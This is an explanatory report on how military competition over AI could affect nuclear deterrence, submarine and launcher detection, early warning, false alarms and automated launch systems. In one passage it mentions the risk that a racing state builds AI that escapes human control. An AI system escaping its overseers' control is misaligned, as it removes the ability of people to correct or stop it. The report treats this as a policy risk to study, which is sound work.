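# How military competition over AI affects nuclear stability, attacks on data centres and cyber conflict

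## What is the military competition over AI, and what could it disturb?

AI competition is the rivalry between states or regions to lead in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, in the chips and data centres behind them, or in their military use. The United States and China are the main rivals. Both have nuclear weapons, and the absence of war between nuclear powers depends partly on conditions that AI could change, such as submarines being impossible to find and leaders having time to check a warning before they act on it. The competition might also lead more states to want nuclear weapons, make data centres a target in war, or encourage bolder hacking.

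### Who competes, and for what

The phrase "AI race" covers contests that differ in who takes part and how fast they move. In the best-known one, companies compete to build frontier models, the most capable general AI systems available. American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, with Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba behind them. This race matters militarily because it may produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Neither exists yet. Some officials and company heads believe that whoever gets there first will gain what *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough. A rival could also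 close the gap by stealing the leading model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the system) or by training its own model on the leader's outputs.

Governments have more control over the competition for chips, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors and few firms can make them. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Since October 2022 American exporters have needed a government licence to sell China chips above a set performance level, and related rules restrict the machines that make them. The reasoning resembles that behind controls on uranium and plutonium, the scarce materials without which nobody can build a nuclear weapon. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found several proposals that treat computing hardware as the counterpart of these materials. The comparison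 has limits, since better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own rules, including by letting Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, ship its H200 model to China under certain conditions.

Armed forces are slower to adopt AI. Perry World House (2026), an international-affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that armed forces gain from a technology mostly by fitting it into their training, doctrine and routines, and less often by inventing it. A country with the best models can therefore trail in their military use. There is little public evidence of how far adoption has gone, especially in the nuclear field. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that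 the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces are racing to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems, but he gives no details, and as head of the Arms Control Association he is arguing for restraint. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), more cautiously report a working assumption that AI in nuclear command mainly serves support tasks such as predictive maintenance and training simulators, rather than targeting or launch decisions.

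Other states take part in some of this competition. Russia has no leading model developer, and its influence comes from its armed forces and nuclear arsenal. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money and energy, and are building large data centres around American chips. Europe has few frontier developers, but the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chip production depends on. India and Pakistan are further from the frontier, but they are nuclear-armed neighbours that fought each other in May 2025, so even modest military AI could matter between them.

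### Is it an arms race?

In an arms race, rivals enlarge or improve their forces in response to each other. Hatz found that scholars tend to reject the term for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and some prefer "technology race". They do accept that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. This distinction seems right, because a country that builds drone swarms may make its rival less secure, while one that uses AI to discover medicines does not.

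There is a separate dispute over whether states are racing to build superintelligence. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. It is much less clear that China is racing too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a strict definition, under which a state races to AGI if it makes its decisions on frontier AI mainly because it wants to get there first. They did not see this in 2025. Governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems, and researchers still moved between countries. Many frontier models were also open-weight, meaning that anyone could download them, and a state that believed world domination was at stake would be unlikely to allow that. Rendall and colleagues came to the same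 view of China in October 2026. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors", including technology companies with an interest in lighter regulation.

This evidence is all public, so it would not reveal a secret programme. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Some of the signs show only that governments are not in charge, since firms can race each other while their governments only watch. Still, the evidence fits a race between companies and a contest over military use better than a race between states to superintelligence.

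Belief in a race can still produce one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this as a game between two states, using illustrative payoffs of which only the order matters. In the view of those who favour racing, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3, which is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the payoff of mutual racing to 1, because haste adds to the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff of racing alone to 3, because the leader may never gain a decisive advantage.

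Under the revised payoffs, a state does equally well by racing alone as it does when both sides hold back. If its rival races, it does better by racing too (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). A state that distrusts its rival therefore has no reason to hold back based on these payoffs alone. The case for restraint also needs the paper's separate claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race.

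### What nuclear deterrence depends on

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. That threat is credible only if a state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden at sea is the standard example, because it could still launch its missiles after an enemy had destroyed every base and silo on land. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities, and a successful one would destroy the opponent's second-strike capability.

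When both sides trust that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither gains by striking first, a condition called crisis stability. Attacks on bases with nuclear roles can strain it. During the fighting of May 2025, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles. A government in Pakistan's position could read such strikes as the start of an attempt to disarm it, and conclude that it must use its nuclear weapons or lose them. In this case, both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

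Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to enlarge or change its forces in peacetime. It looks weak at present. SIPRI reports that nuclear advocates in the United States want to put more warheads on existing launchers in response to China's new deployments.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people that warn of attack and carry launch orders. It includes the early-warning satellite that detects the heat of a missile launch and the officer who has to decide whether the warning is real. Nuclear proliferation is horizontal when another state acquires nuclear weapons and vertical when an existing arsenal grows. North Korea is an example of both, since it first tested a bomb in 2006 and SIPRI now estimates that it has about 60 warheads.

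In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, even if none of them wants war. The United States describes its planned Golden Dome missile shield as a defence, but officials in Moscow or Beijing may see it as a shield that could stop the few missiles they had left after an American first strike.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

These conditions were already weakening in 2026, for reasons that have little to do with AI. SIPRI estimates that nine states held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert. Russia and the United States own around 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China has about 620, and its arsenal is growing faster than any other. Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)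 Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026), a summary for Indian examination candidates, lists 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. Kristensen and Korda explain that the world total still falls each year only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. Their estimate of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year, partly because they reassessed Russia's forces.

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The American and Russian presidents signed it in 2010, and it capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the German broadcaster DW reported. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that President Putin proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to the limits informally for another year, and that Washington never formally replied. President Trump said he wanted a better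 treaty, and his officials also wanted to address Russia's tactical weapons and China's build-up. China declined to take part, saying the two larger powers should cut first. Russia said it would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did. The expiry also ended the official declarations from which outsiders learned the size of deployed forces.

Three months later, on 22 May, the review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) closed without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and the nuclear powers undertake to pursue disarmament. Disagreement over Iran blocked the last attempt at consensus. By then the text no longer mentioned maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome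 amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty still binds its 191 parties. On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls the language of that agreement modest and non-committal.

### From competition to war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list three ways in which AI could undermine deterrence, besides preventive war:

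- Autonomous weapons, such as swarms of small armed drones, could do serious harm without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim answers with force. They could also strike missiles and command posts very quickly.
- AI-assisted intelligence could locate land-based missiles and submarines, which would make a disarming strike more feasible. The mere impression that a rival can do this might push a state towards launching on an ambiguous warning.
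- AI in military decision-making could introduce errors, give an enemy something to manipulate, and leave leaders less time to telephone each other. The authors allow that such systems might also prove more reliable than people.

In a preventive war, by contrast, a state attacks because it fears what its rival's AI will be able to do later. The same fear motivates Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal under which states would threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects to deter bids for AI dominance.

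Rendall and colleagues consider a wider range of risks. A state that races may lose, set off a war, or build AI that escapes human control. Their account of war puts more emphasis on uncertainty. Governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, so two of them may judge the balance of power differently and both enter a crisis expecting to win. One of them may also have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it. Forecasts of superintelligence may also convince a state that its deterrent will soon be worthless. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence, but a mistaken fear of losing its deterrent can still make a government quick to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless research, unless that rival was visibly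 close to a decisive lead. They worry more about a crisis over Taiwan, because a race would add the island's chip industry to an existing dispute.

Both papers deal mainly with states that already have nuclear weapons. The same fears could also lead a weaker state to seek a bomb.

### Technology or competition?

Much of what these papers describe could happen without an AI race. One way to sort the effects is to ask whether each would occur if AI advanced at the same rate but states were not competing over it. This hypothetical has to include the older nuclear rivalry, because without it nobody would be hunting submarines.

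Submarine detection would probably improve even without military competition over AI, because the methods for analysing images and sensor data have many civilian uses and any navy could adopt them. Officers would probably also trust a machine's advice too readily without such competition. A preventive attack on an AI programme does depend on competition, because it requires a rival whose progress looks like a threat. Many cases fall in between. An air force might buy an AI targeting aid with or without competition, but it has more reason to cut short the testing if it believes that its opponent already has one.

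Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar distinction when they ask what a race adds to the nuclear dangers of AI. They argue that in a race, governments give less weight to reducing risks, have less time to calm crises or reach agreements, and face more tension with their opponents. This is plausible, but they infer it from incentives rather than measurements. What a race adds also depends partly on how fast AI advances, which the test holds fixed. If rivalry between states speeds up AI development, even the effects that would have happened anyway will come sooner. It is hard to know how much rivalry speeds it up, because companies also have commercial reasons to hurry.

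## Can AI help one nuclear power find and destroy another's weapons?

AI can help find nuclear weapons, and American analysts already use it to sort the satellite images they use for much of their targeting. But disarming a nuclear power is much harder than finding some of its weapons, because the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. How much AI changes this depends on where the target country keeps its weapons and how it responds.

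### How a disarming strike would work

For each weapon, the attacker has to detect an object that might be a launcher, identify it as one, track it until a warhead arrives and hit it. The attacker then has to confirm the result soon enough to fire again if the first shot missed.

Missile silos can't move, so satellites can map them in peacetime. They are hard to destroy because they are reinforced, and a warhead must land very close to destroy the missile inside. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that better accuracy has undone much of this protection. In a summary for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent by 2017. They attribute the gain to missile guidance and more accurate positioning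 of submarines, so AI had little to do with it.

A mobile launcher is a heavy lorry that carries a missile and can hide in a forest or a tunnel. Suppose a satellite spots one and the attacker fires a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could by then be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker therefore has to keep the launcher in view almost continuously.

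AI is most useful here because it can combine ("fuse") data from different sensors. A radar satellite may pick up a large vehicle under cloud, an intercepted radio message may place a missile unit somewhere in the same valley, and an older photograph may show which garage the unit uses. Each clue is weak alone, but software can match them quickly, which leaves the launcher less time to move. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that machine learning already does much of the first sorting of American satellite images, because there are too many for people to examine.

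Navies look for submarines mainly by sound, and machine learning could help them pick out the faint sound of a submarine's engine from the noise of merchant ships. Rehman (2025), writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI could also detect submarines from tiny changes in water temperature or the traces of a wake. He presents these as possibilities, not current capabilities.

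AI can only analyse signals that sensors have recorded, and a country that finds a submarine still needs a torpedo within range to destroy it. AI might help more with the last step, carrying out the attack. Long describes a system that would detect when a missile had failed at launch, search for another that could cover the same target, and calculate whether reassigning it would leave a different target uncovered. He considers it risky to let such a system redesign an attack by itself, even after a president had authorised the attack.

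### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Suppose the victim has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is that probability raised to the power of 100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

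To destroy a launcher, the attacker must detect, identify, track and hit it. If each step works 99 per cent of the time, the attacker has about a 96 per cent chance of destroying any one launcher, but less than a 2 per cent chance of destroying all 100. Even if AI made detection, identification and tracking perfect, a 99 per cent chance of hitting would leave the attacker in the middle row of the table. An attacker that confirms a launcher has survived can shoot again, but the launcher may have fired by then.

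In practice, failures often share a cause, such as a faulty satellite or a leak that warns every crew at once. This makes complete success more likely, but failure much worse. Suppose an attacker usually has a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, but one time in ten a new kind of decoy fools its identification software and the chance drops to 50 per cent. On average the attacker still destroys about 95 per cent of the launchers, as in the first row, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 per cent to about 81 per cent. When the decoy works, about 50 launchers survive instead of five.

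The attacker would also struggle to estimate the shared risk, because testing missiles and sensors one by one doesn't reveal it. AI can add to this risk if a single model identifies all the targets. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists three main factors in how dangerous a nuclear use of AI is, including how far the AI system becomes a single point of failure.

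An attacker could perhaps accept a few surviving weapons, but each might destroy a city. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, describes an optimistic school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. This seems right for a leader at peace, since a first strike with a 90 per cent chance of success also carries a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on his own country. It is less reassuring in a crisis, when a leader who expects an attack anyway may compare retaliation by the enemy's five surviving launchers with a first strike by all hundred.

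### The Scud hunt and Cold War tracking

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The American-led coalition controlled the air but, according to Lieber and Press, had "enormous difficulty" finding the launchers. Its task was in some ways easier than a disarming strike, because each launch revealed a position and the coalition could keep searching for weeks. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power has to find the launchers before any of them fires.

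Lieber and Press argue that the technology has improved since the Scud hunt. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors, and can send what they collect to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press still call finding mobile forces a major challenge. Nobody has tried the newer equipment against a nuclear power that had dispersed its launchers for war, so analysts can only infer how large the improvement is.

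Efforts to find nuclear weapons have been more successful at sea. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) traces the intelligence work behind such successes. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, lists the main systems it covers, including the Sound Surveillance System (a network of underwater microphones) and a later version towed by ships. The Navy and the National Security Agency also intercepted Soviet signals, and satellites that intercepted signals helped to map and track mobile missiles on land. Long and Green conclude that second-strike forces have been "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit".

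Ross admires the research, but he expects critics to object to how often it uses "likely" and "could have" in describing American intelligence capabilities. Following a submarine in peacetime is also different from sinking a whole fleet within minutes, which the United States never attempted. The findings about Soviet submarines may not apply to others. Snyder and Pelopidas, in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines have become vulnerable.

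These successes came before modern AI and any race over it. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving its sensors and precision weapons in any case, because it needs them for conventional wars. Consistent with this, Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran. The ability to find another state's launchers could therefore grow as a by-product of conventional military work. Competition over AI would give that state more reason to assume the worst about this ability.

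### Hiding from a better hunter

*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argues that states will lose this protection. When sensors are everywhere and software can analyse what they collect, an enemy may reliably find even mobile missiles and submarines. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February 2026 raised a similar concern.

James Fearon disagrees, even about superintelligence, in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse it against the real target. A country can test an air traffic system and correct its faults, but it gets only one attempt at a disarming strike. Simulations might help, but they rest on assumptions that nobody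 can check, so even if a better model gave a more precise estimate, nobody would know whether it was more accurate. Fearon also cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining the sensor data for such a strike may be beyond any computer because too much information is missing.

The targeted state can also make its weapons harder to find and destroy. It could build more decoys, keep bombers in the air or choose hiding places at random, so that no AI could predict them from past behaviour. If submarines ever became unable to hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not reach them. A frightened state might even hide nuclear weapons inside its opponent's territory.

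Some of these measures are dangerous in themselves. A bomb in a foreign city, for example, is harder to guard than one in a silo. Fearon accepts that the arms race needed to restore a secure deterrent could bring new risks. He also accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike until the victim adapted, and that politics and bureaucracy would affect how long that adaptation took. His main claim is only that an attacker is unlikely to gain high confidence of success against a state that has arranged its forces well.

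Lieber and Press think the most powerful countries can still keep their forces safe, but that weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle. Fearon argues that even North Korea is secure against invasion, but only if it deploys its weapons so that enough would survive an attack. It is unclear whether a poor state can afford to do that against an opponent whose sensors keep improving. Russia has more room for error because it has thousands of warheads.

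### Missile defence and Golden Dome

The same arithmetic shows why the Golden Dome missile shield worries Moscow and Beijing. In the first row of the table, each launcher has a 5 per cent chance of surviving. If each carries one warhead and the shield stops four in five missiles, the chance that a given launcher survives and gets its warhead through is 1 per cent. The chance that no warhead gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to 37 per cent. RNA Media, reporting on SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, gives Golden Dome's estimated cost as $1.2 trillion.

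AI could help missile defences track many objects at once and predict where they are going. According to the SIPRI study *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on software that predicts the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way to their target.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike, because the other side can add decoys and manoeuvring weapons or use something other than missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon links this partly to its fear of American missile defence. Saalman notes that in August 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that travelled through low orbit before heading for its target. The arithmetic above suggests that even a very imperfect defence could alarm an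 opponent. Fearon's argument is therefore more useful for predicting whether a leader would dare to attack than whether the other side would build more weapons.

### What Chinese analysts fear

Much of the Chinese concern that Saalman describes comes from a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They argued that AI could do harm just by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible. They cited Chinese and Russian fears that the United States would learn to track mobile launchers, and noted that stealthy uncrewed weapons might make an attack less risky for the attacker. Leaders on both sides would then feel more pressure to strike first. States that felt exposed might build more dangerous weapons or deploy unsafe AI to catch up.

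Chen and Zhu also suggested that, as a remedy, a state could attack the enemy's detection equipment or deceive it with false data, including AI-generated data. They recognised that this could cause accidental escalation. A country that blinds its rival's satellites to protect its launchers may appear to be preparing an attack.

The same report also includes the optimistic argument that stronger silos could preserve a second-strike capability and better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information. Saalman notes that Chinese authors draw heavily on Western writing, so their fears may partly reflect American debates. The report is eight years old, but Chinese interest in the subject has continued. Yuan (2026) writes that analysts in China closely follow AI's effect on intelligence and reconnaissance.

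China has also changed its forces in ways that would make them harder to destroy, although it has reasons other than AI to do so. It has enlarged its arsenal and, according to a Pentagon estimate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), replaced the JL-2 missiles on its submarines with longer-range JL-3s. A JL-2 fired from waters near China can't reach the continental United States. Longer-range missiles let a submarine threaten more targets while it stays near home, where enemy ships find it harder to follow. Rehman reports that some Chinese analysts are also interested in using large groups of underwater drones to track American missile submarines as they pass through narrow waters.

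### When a state wrongly believes it is vulnerable

Leaders act on what they believe about their forces, and they can't test whether an enemy has found their submarines. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on these beliefs, regardless of what AI can actually do.

Suppose during a crisis over Taiwan, China's leaders wrongly conclude that American AI has located most of their launchers. They send the launchers out of their garages and raise the alert level, as they would if the launchers really had been located. American officials know they can't locate most of the launchers, so they see no defensive reason for the alert and may take it as preparation for an attack. The mistake would be hard to correct, because Washington would have to reveal what its sensors can and can't see, and Beijing might not believe it.

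The attacker can also wrongly believe that it has found every launcher, when its software has learned to recognise only the ones that the victim leaves in view. Fearon doubts that such confidence would lead to a planned attack in peacetime, given the risks. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike.

Mistaken beliefs also affect what states do in peacetime. Su, Wan and colleagues argue in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that fear of falling behind may lead a state to diversify its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. Competition over AI adds to this fear because governments and companies have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do. Rehman suggests that American officials should be more careful about claiming that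 AI will produce wonder weapons.

AI could also make nuclear forces safer. Long thinks it could help restore communications after an attack and predict which parts of a missile system need repair. Leaders who trust that their orders will still get through have less reason to launch early. Rehman describes underwater drones that could imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, so an enemy wouldn't know which one to follow. He thinks this uncertainty might discourage a first strike but could also lead states to build more weapons and spy on each other more aggressively.

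## What happens when AI enters nuclear warning and decision-making?

Launch on warning lets a country fire its missiles before an attack can destroy them, but it forces a leader to act on reports from sensors and computers before anything has exploded. AI could make those reports faster and more accurate, but it could also make a mistaken report more convincing.

### From sensor to leader

Suppose a missile needs 30 minutes to reach its target. Satellites detect the heat of the launch within two minutes, officers spend five minutes checking the report, and crews need eight minutes to receive an order to fire back and get their missiles out of the silos. That leaves the leader 15 minutes to decide. These numbers are illustrative, but *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, gives a similar figure of 15 to 30 minutes for verifying an attack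 and weighing a response.

The same commentary warns that hypersonic glide weapons cut this to less than ten minutes, because sensors detect them later. That figure probably assumes that a government waits for radar to confirm the attack, because satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that carries the glider. John Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, notes that leaders may have days or weeks to make nuclear decisions in other situations.

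AI could enter at almost every step between the sensor and the launch crew:

| Step | What happens | Existing or proposed use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars record a possible launch | Picking out launches from large amounts of sensor data |
| Assessment | Officers compare sensors and intelligence | Combining reports and flagging unusual activity |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader on the options | Summarising evidence and comparing courses of action |
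| Decision | The leader decides whether to launch | None announced, and most nuclear powers have pledged to keep humans in control |
| Execution | Crews receive and carry out the order | Protecting networks from hackers and choosing new targets |

Little about the use of AI in nuclear warning and decision-making is publicly documented. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear power intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp mentioned progress on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack.

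Nuclear command also has no clear boundary. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 of its systems, and many ordinary intelligence and communications networks feed into them. Shanahan worries most about these ordinary networks. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports of troop movements, and a colleague might copy the summary into a briefing on whether an attack is likely. The leader who reads the briefing would not know that AI had shaped it.

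### The pressure to automate

A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening (a false positive) or miss a real one (a false negative). Engineers can often reduce one error by accepting more of the other, for example by letting a fainter signal set off the alarm. A state that expects a sudden disarming strike has good reason to fear a miss. Su and colleagues argue that worries about both errors could push states to use AI more widely and quickly.

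Shorter warning times add to the pressure. If a rival deploys missiles that arrive sooner, a government may give software a task that an officer used to perform. The rival may then worry about a mistaken launch and raise its own readiness, which seems to confirm the first government's fears. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, quoted in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), went much further in 2019, arguing that the United States may need an automated response system based on AI.

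Faster missiles would create this pressure even without competition over AI. But the competition also makes each government suspect that its rival's software is already faster, and neither can inspect the other's systems to find out. This suspicion makes them more tempted to cut testing short.

AI could also give leaders more time. In the example above, software that cut the officers' check from five minutes to one would leave the leader 19 minutes instead of 15. But the armed forces could use those four minutes to offer more complicated attack options, or a rival's faster missiles could cancel the gain.

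Software could reduce errors too, since it can compare far more sensor readings than a tired officer can. But Su and colleagues point out that AI systems have very little data on nuclear crises to learn from. Developers can teach software what a harmless signal looks like using the many space launches, missile tests and instances of sun glare recorded on ordinary days, but they have no such record of nuclear attacks and must simulate them.

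### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found that neither had detected any missiles.

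The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system Oko indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, did not report the warning to his superiors. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than the handful of missiles Oko showed. Schwartz and Horowitz think a report could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation, though nobody can know, since Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning.

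None of these systems used modern AI. In each case, people caught the error by using information that didn't come from the failed part, either data from other sensors or their own expectations of how a war would begin. An AI system that merged all the sensors into a single estimate could remove that independent check. But a well-designed AI system could have helped in 1980 by comparing the displays with the raw sensor data and detecting the mismatch immediately.

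A computer can also mislead people without breaking down. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness. Its results contributed to a scare later in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

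### When should a leader believe an alarm?

How much a leader should trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a system raises a false alarm once in 100,000 days, or about once in 274 years, and catches nearly every real attack. If the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, a billion such days would include about 1,000 real attacks and 10,000 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of the 11,000 alarms would be real.

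If the daily chance of an attack is one in a thousand, a million days would include about 1,000 attacks and only ten false alarms. An alarm would then be real about 99 per cent of the time, even though the equipment is the same. The table also shows what happens if AI makes false alarms ten times rarer.

| Daily chance of attack | Chance an alarm is real, with one false alarm in 100,000 days | Chance an alarm is real, with one false alarm in a million days |
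|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

In quiet times, the better system helps a great deal, but half of its alarms would still be false. In a severe crisis, it hardly changes what a leader should believe, because the leader already has strong reason to believe the alarm. Even so, it would prevent some disasters by raising fewer false alarms.

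Leaders have to estimate the daily chance of an attack from politics and intelligence, and they can be badly wrong. If the true chance is one in a million but a frightened government thinks it is one in a thousand, the government will be 99 per cent sure of an alarm that has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. Competition over AI could therefore make a false alarm more dangerous even if the warning system does not change, because a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive lead, or to attack in order to prevent one, will find the same alarm more convincing.

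Crises may also cause more false alarms, because both sides move forces and hold exercises. If the false alarm rate rose tenfold, to one in 10,000 days, and the daily chance of attack was one in a thousand, about 91 per cent of alarms would still be real. Lowering the threshold for an alarm could also raise the rate tenfold in peacetime, and only about 1 per cent of alarms would then be real.

A second sensor helps much more, as long as its false alarms are independent of the first sensor's. If each sensor raised a false alarm once in 100,000 days, both would raise one on the same day only once in 10 billion days, so even in quiet times a double alarm would almost certainly be real. But if one in a hundred of the first sensor's false alarms had a cause that also set off the second, the chance that a double alarm was real would drop to about 91 per cent. Using the same AI model to interpret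 data from both sensors could create a shared cause of false alarms.

### Perimeter and automated threats

During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system that did not need to act on a warning at all. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, watched for signs that a nuclear weapon had already exploded on Soviet territory. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone had switched it on, it worked as follows:

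1. Sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion.
2. If they found one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
3. If the link was dead, it assumed that the leaders were too, and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker.

Perimeter was only partly automatic, since the officer still had to act. It could have made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait out a doubtful alarm, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. It was also dangerous, because a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might have looked like an attack that had killed the leadership.

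Schwartz and Horowitz focus more on whether a state could use automation to make threats. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Similarly, a government that hands the launch decision to a machine gives up some of its ability to back down.

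To test this, they ran experiments on British members of parliament and two representative samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian warning to NATO not to help Estonia. Some read an ambiguous threat, while others read an explicit nuclear threat that Russia would carry out either by ordinary means or through an automated launch system. Participants then judged how likely Russia was to use nuclear weapons and whether their own country should give in.

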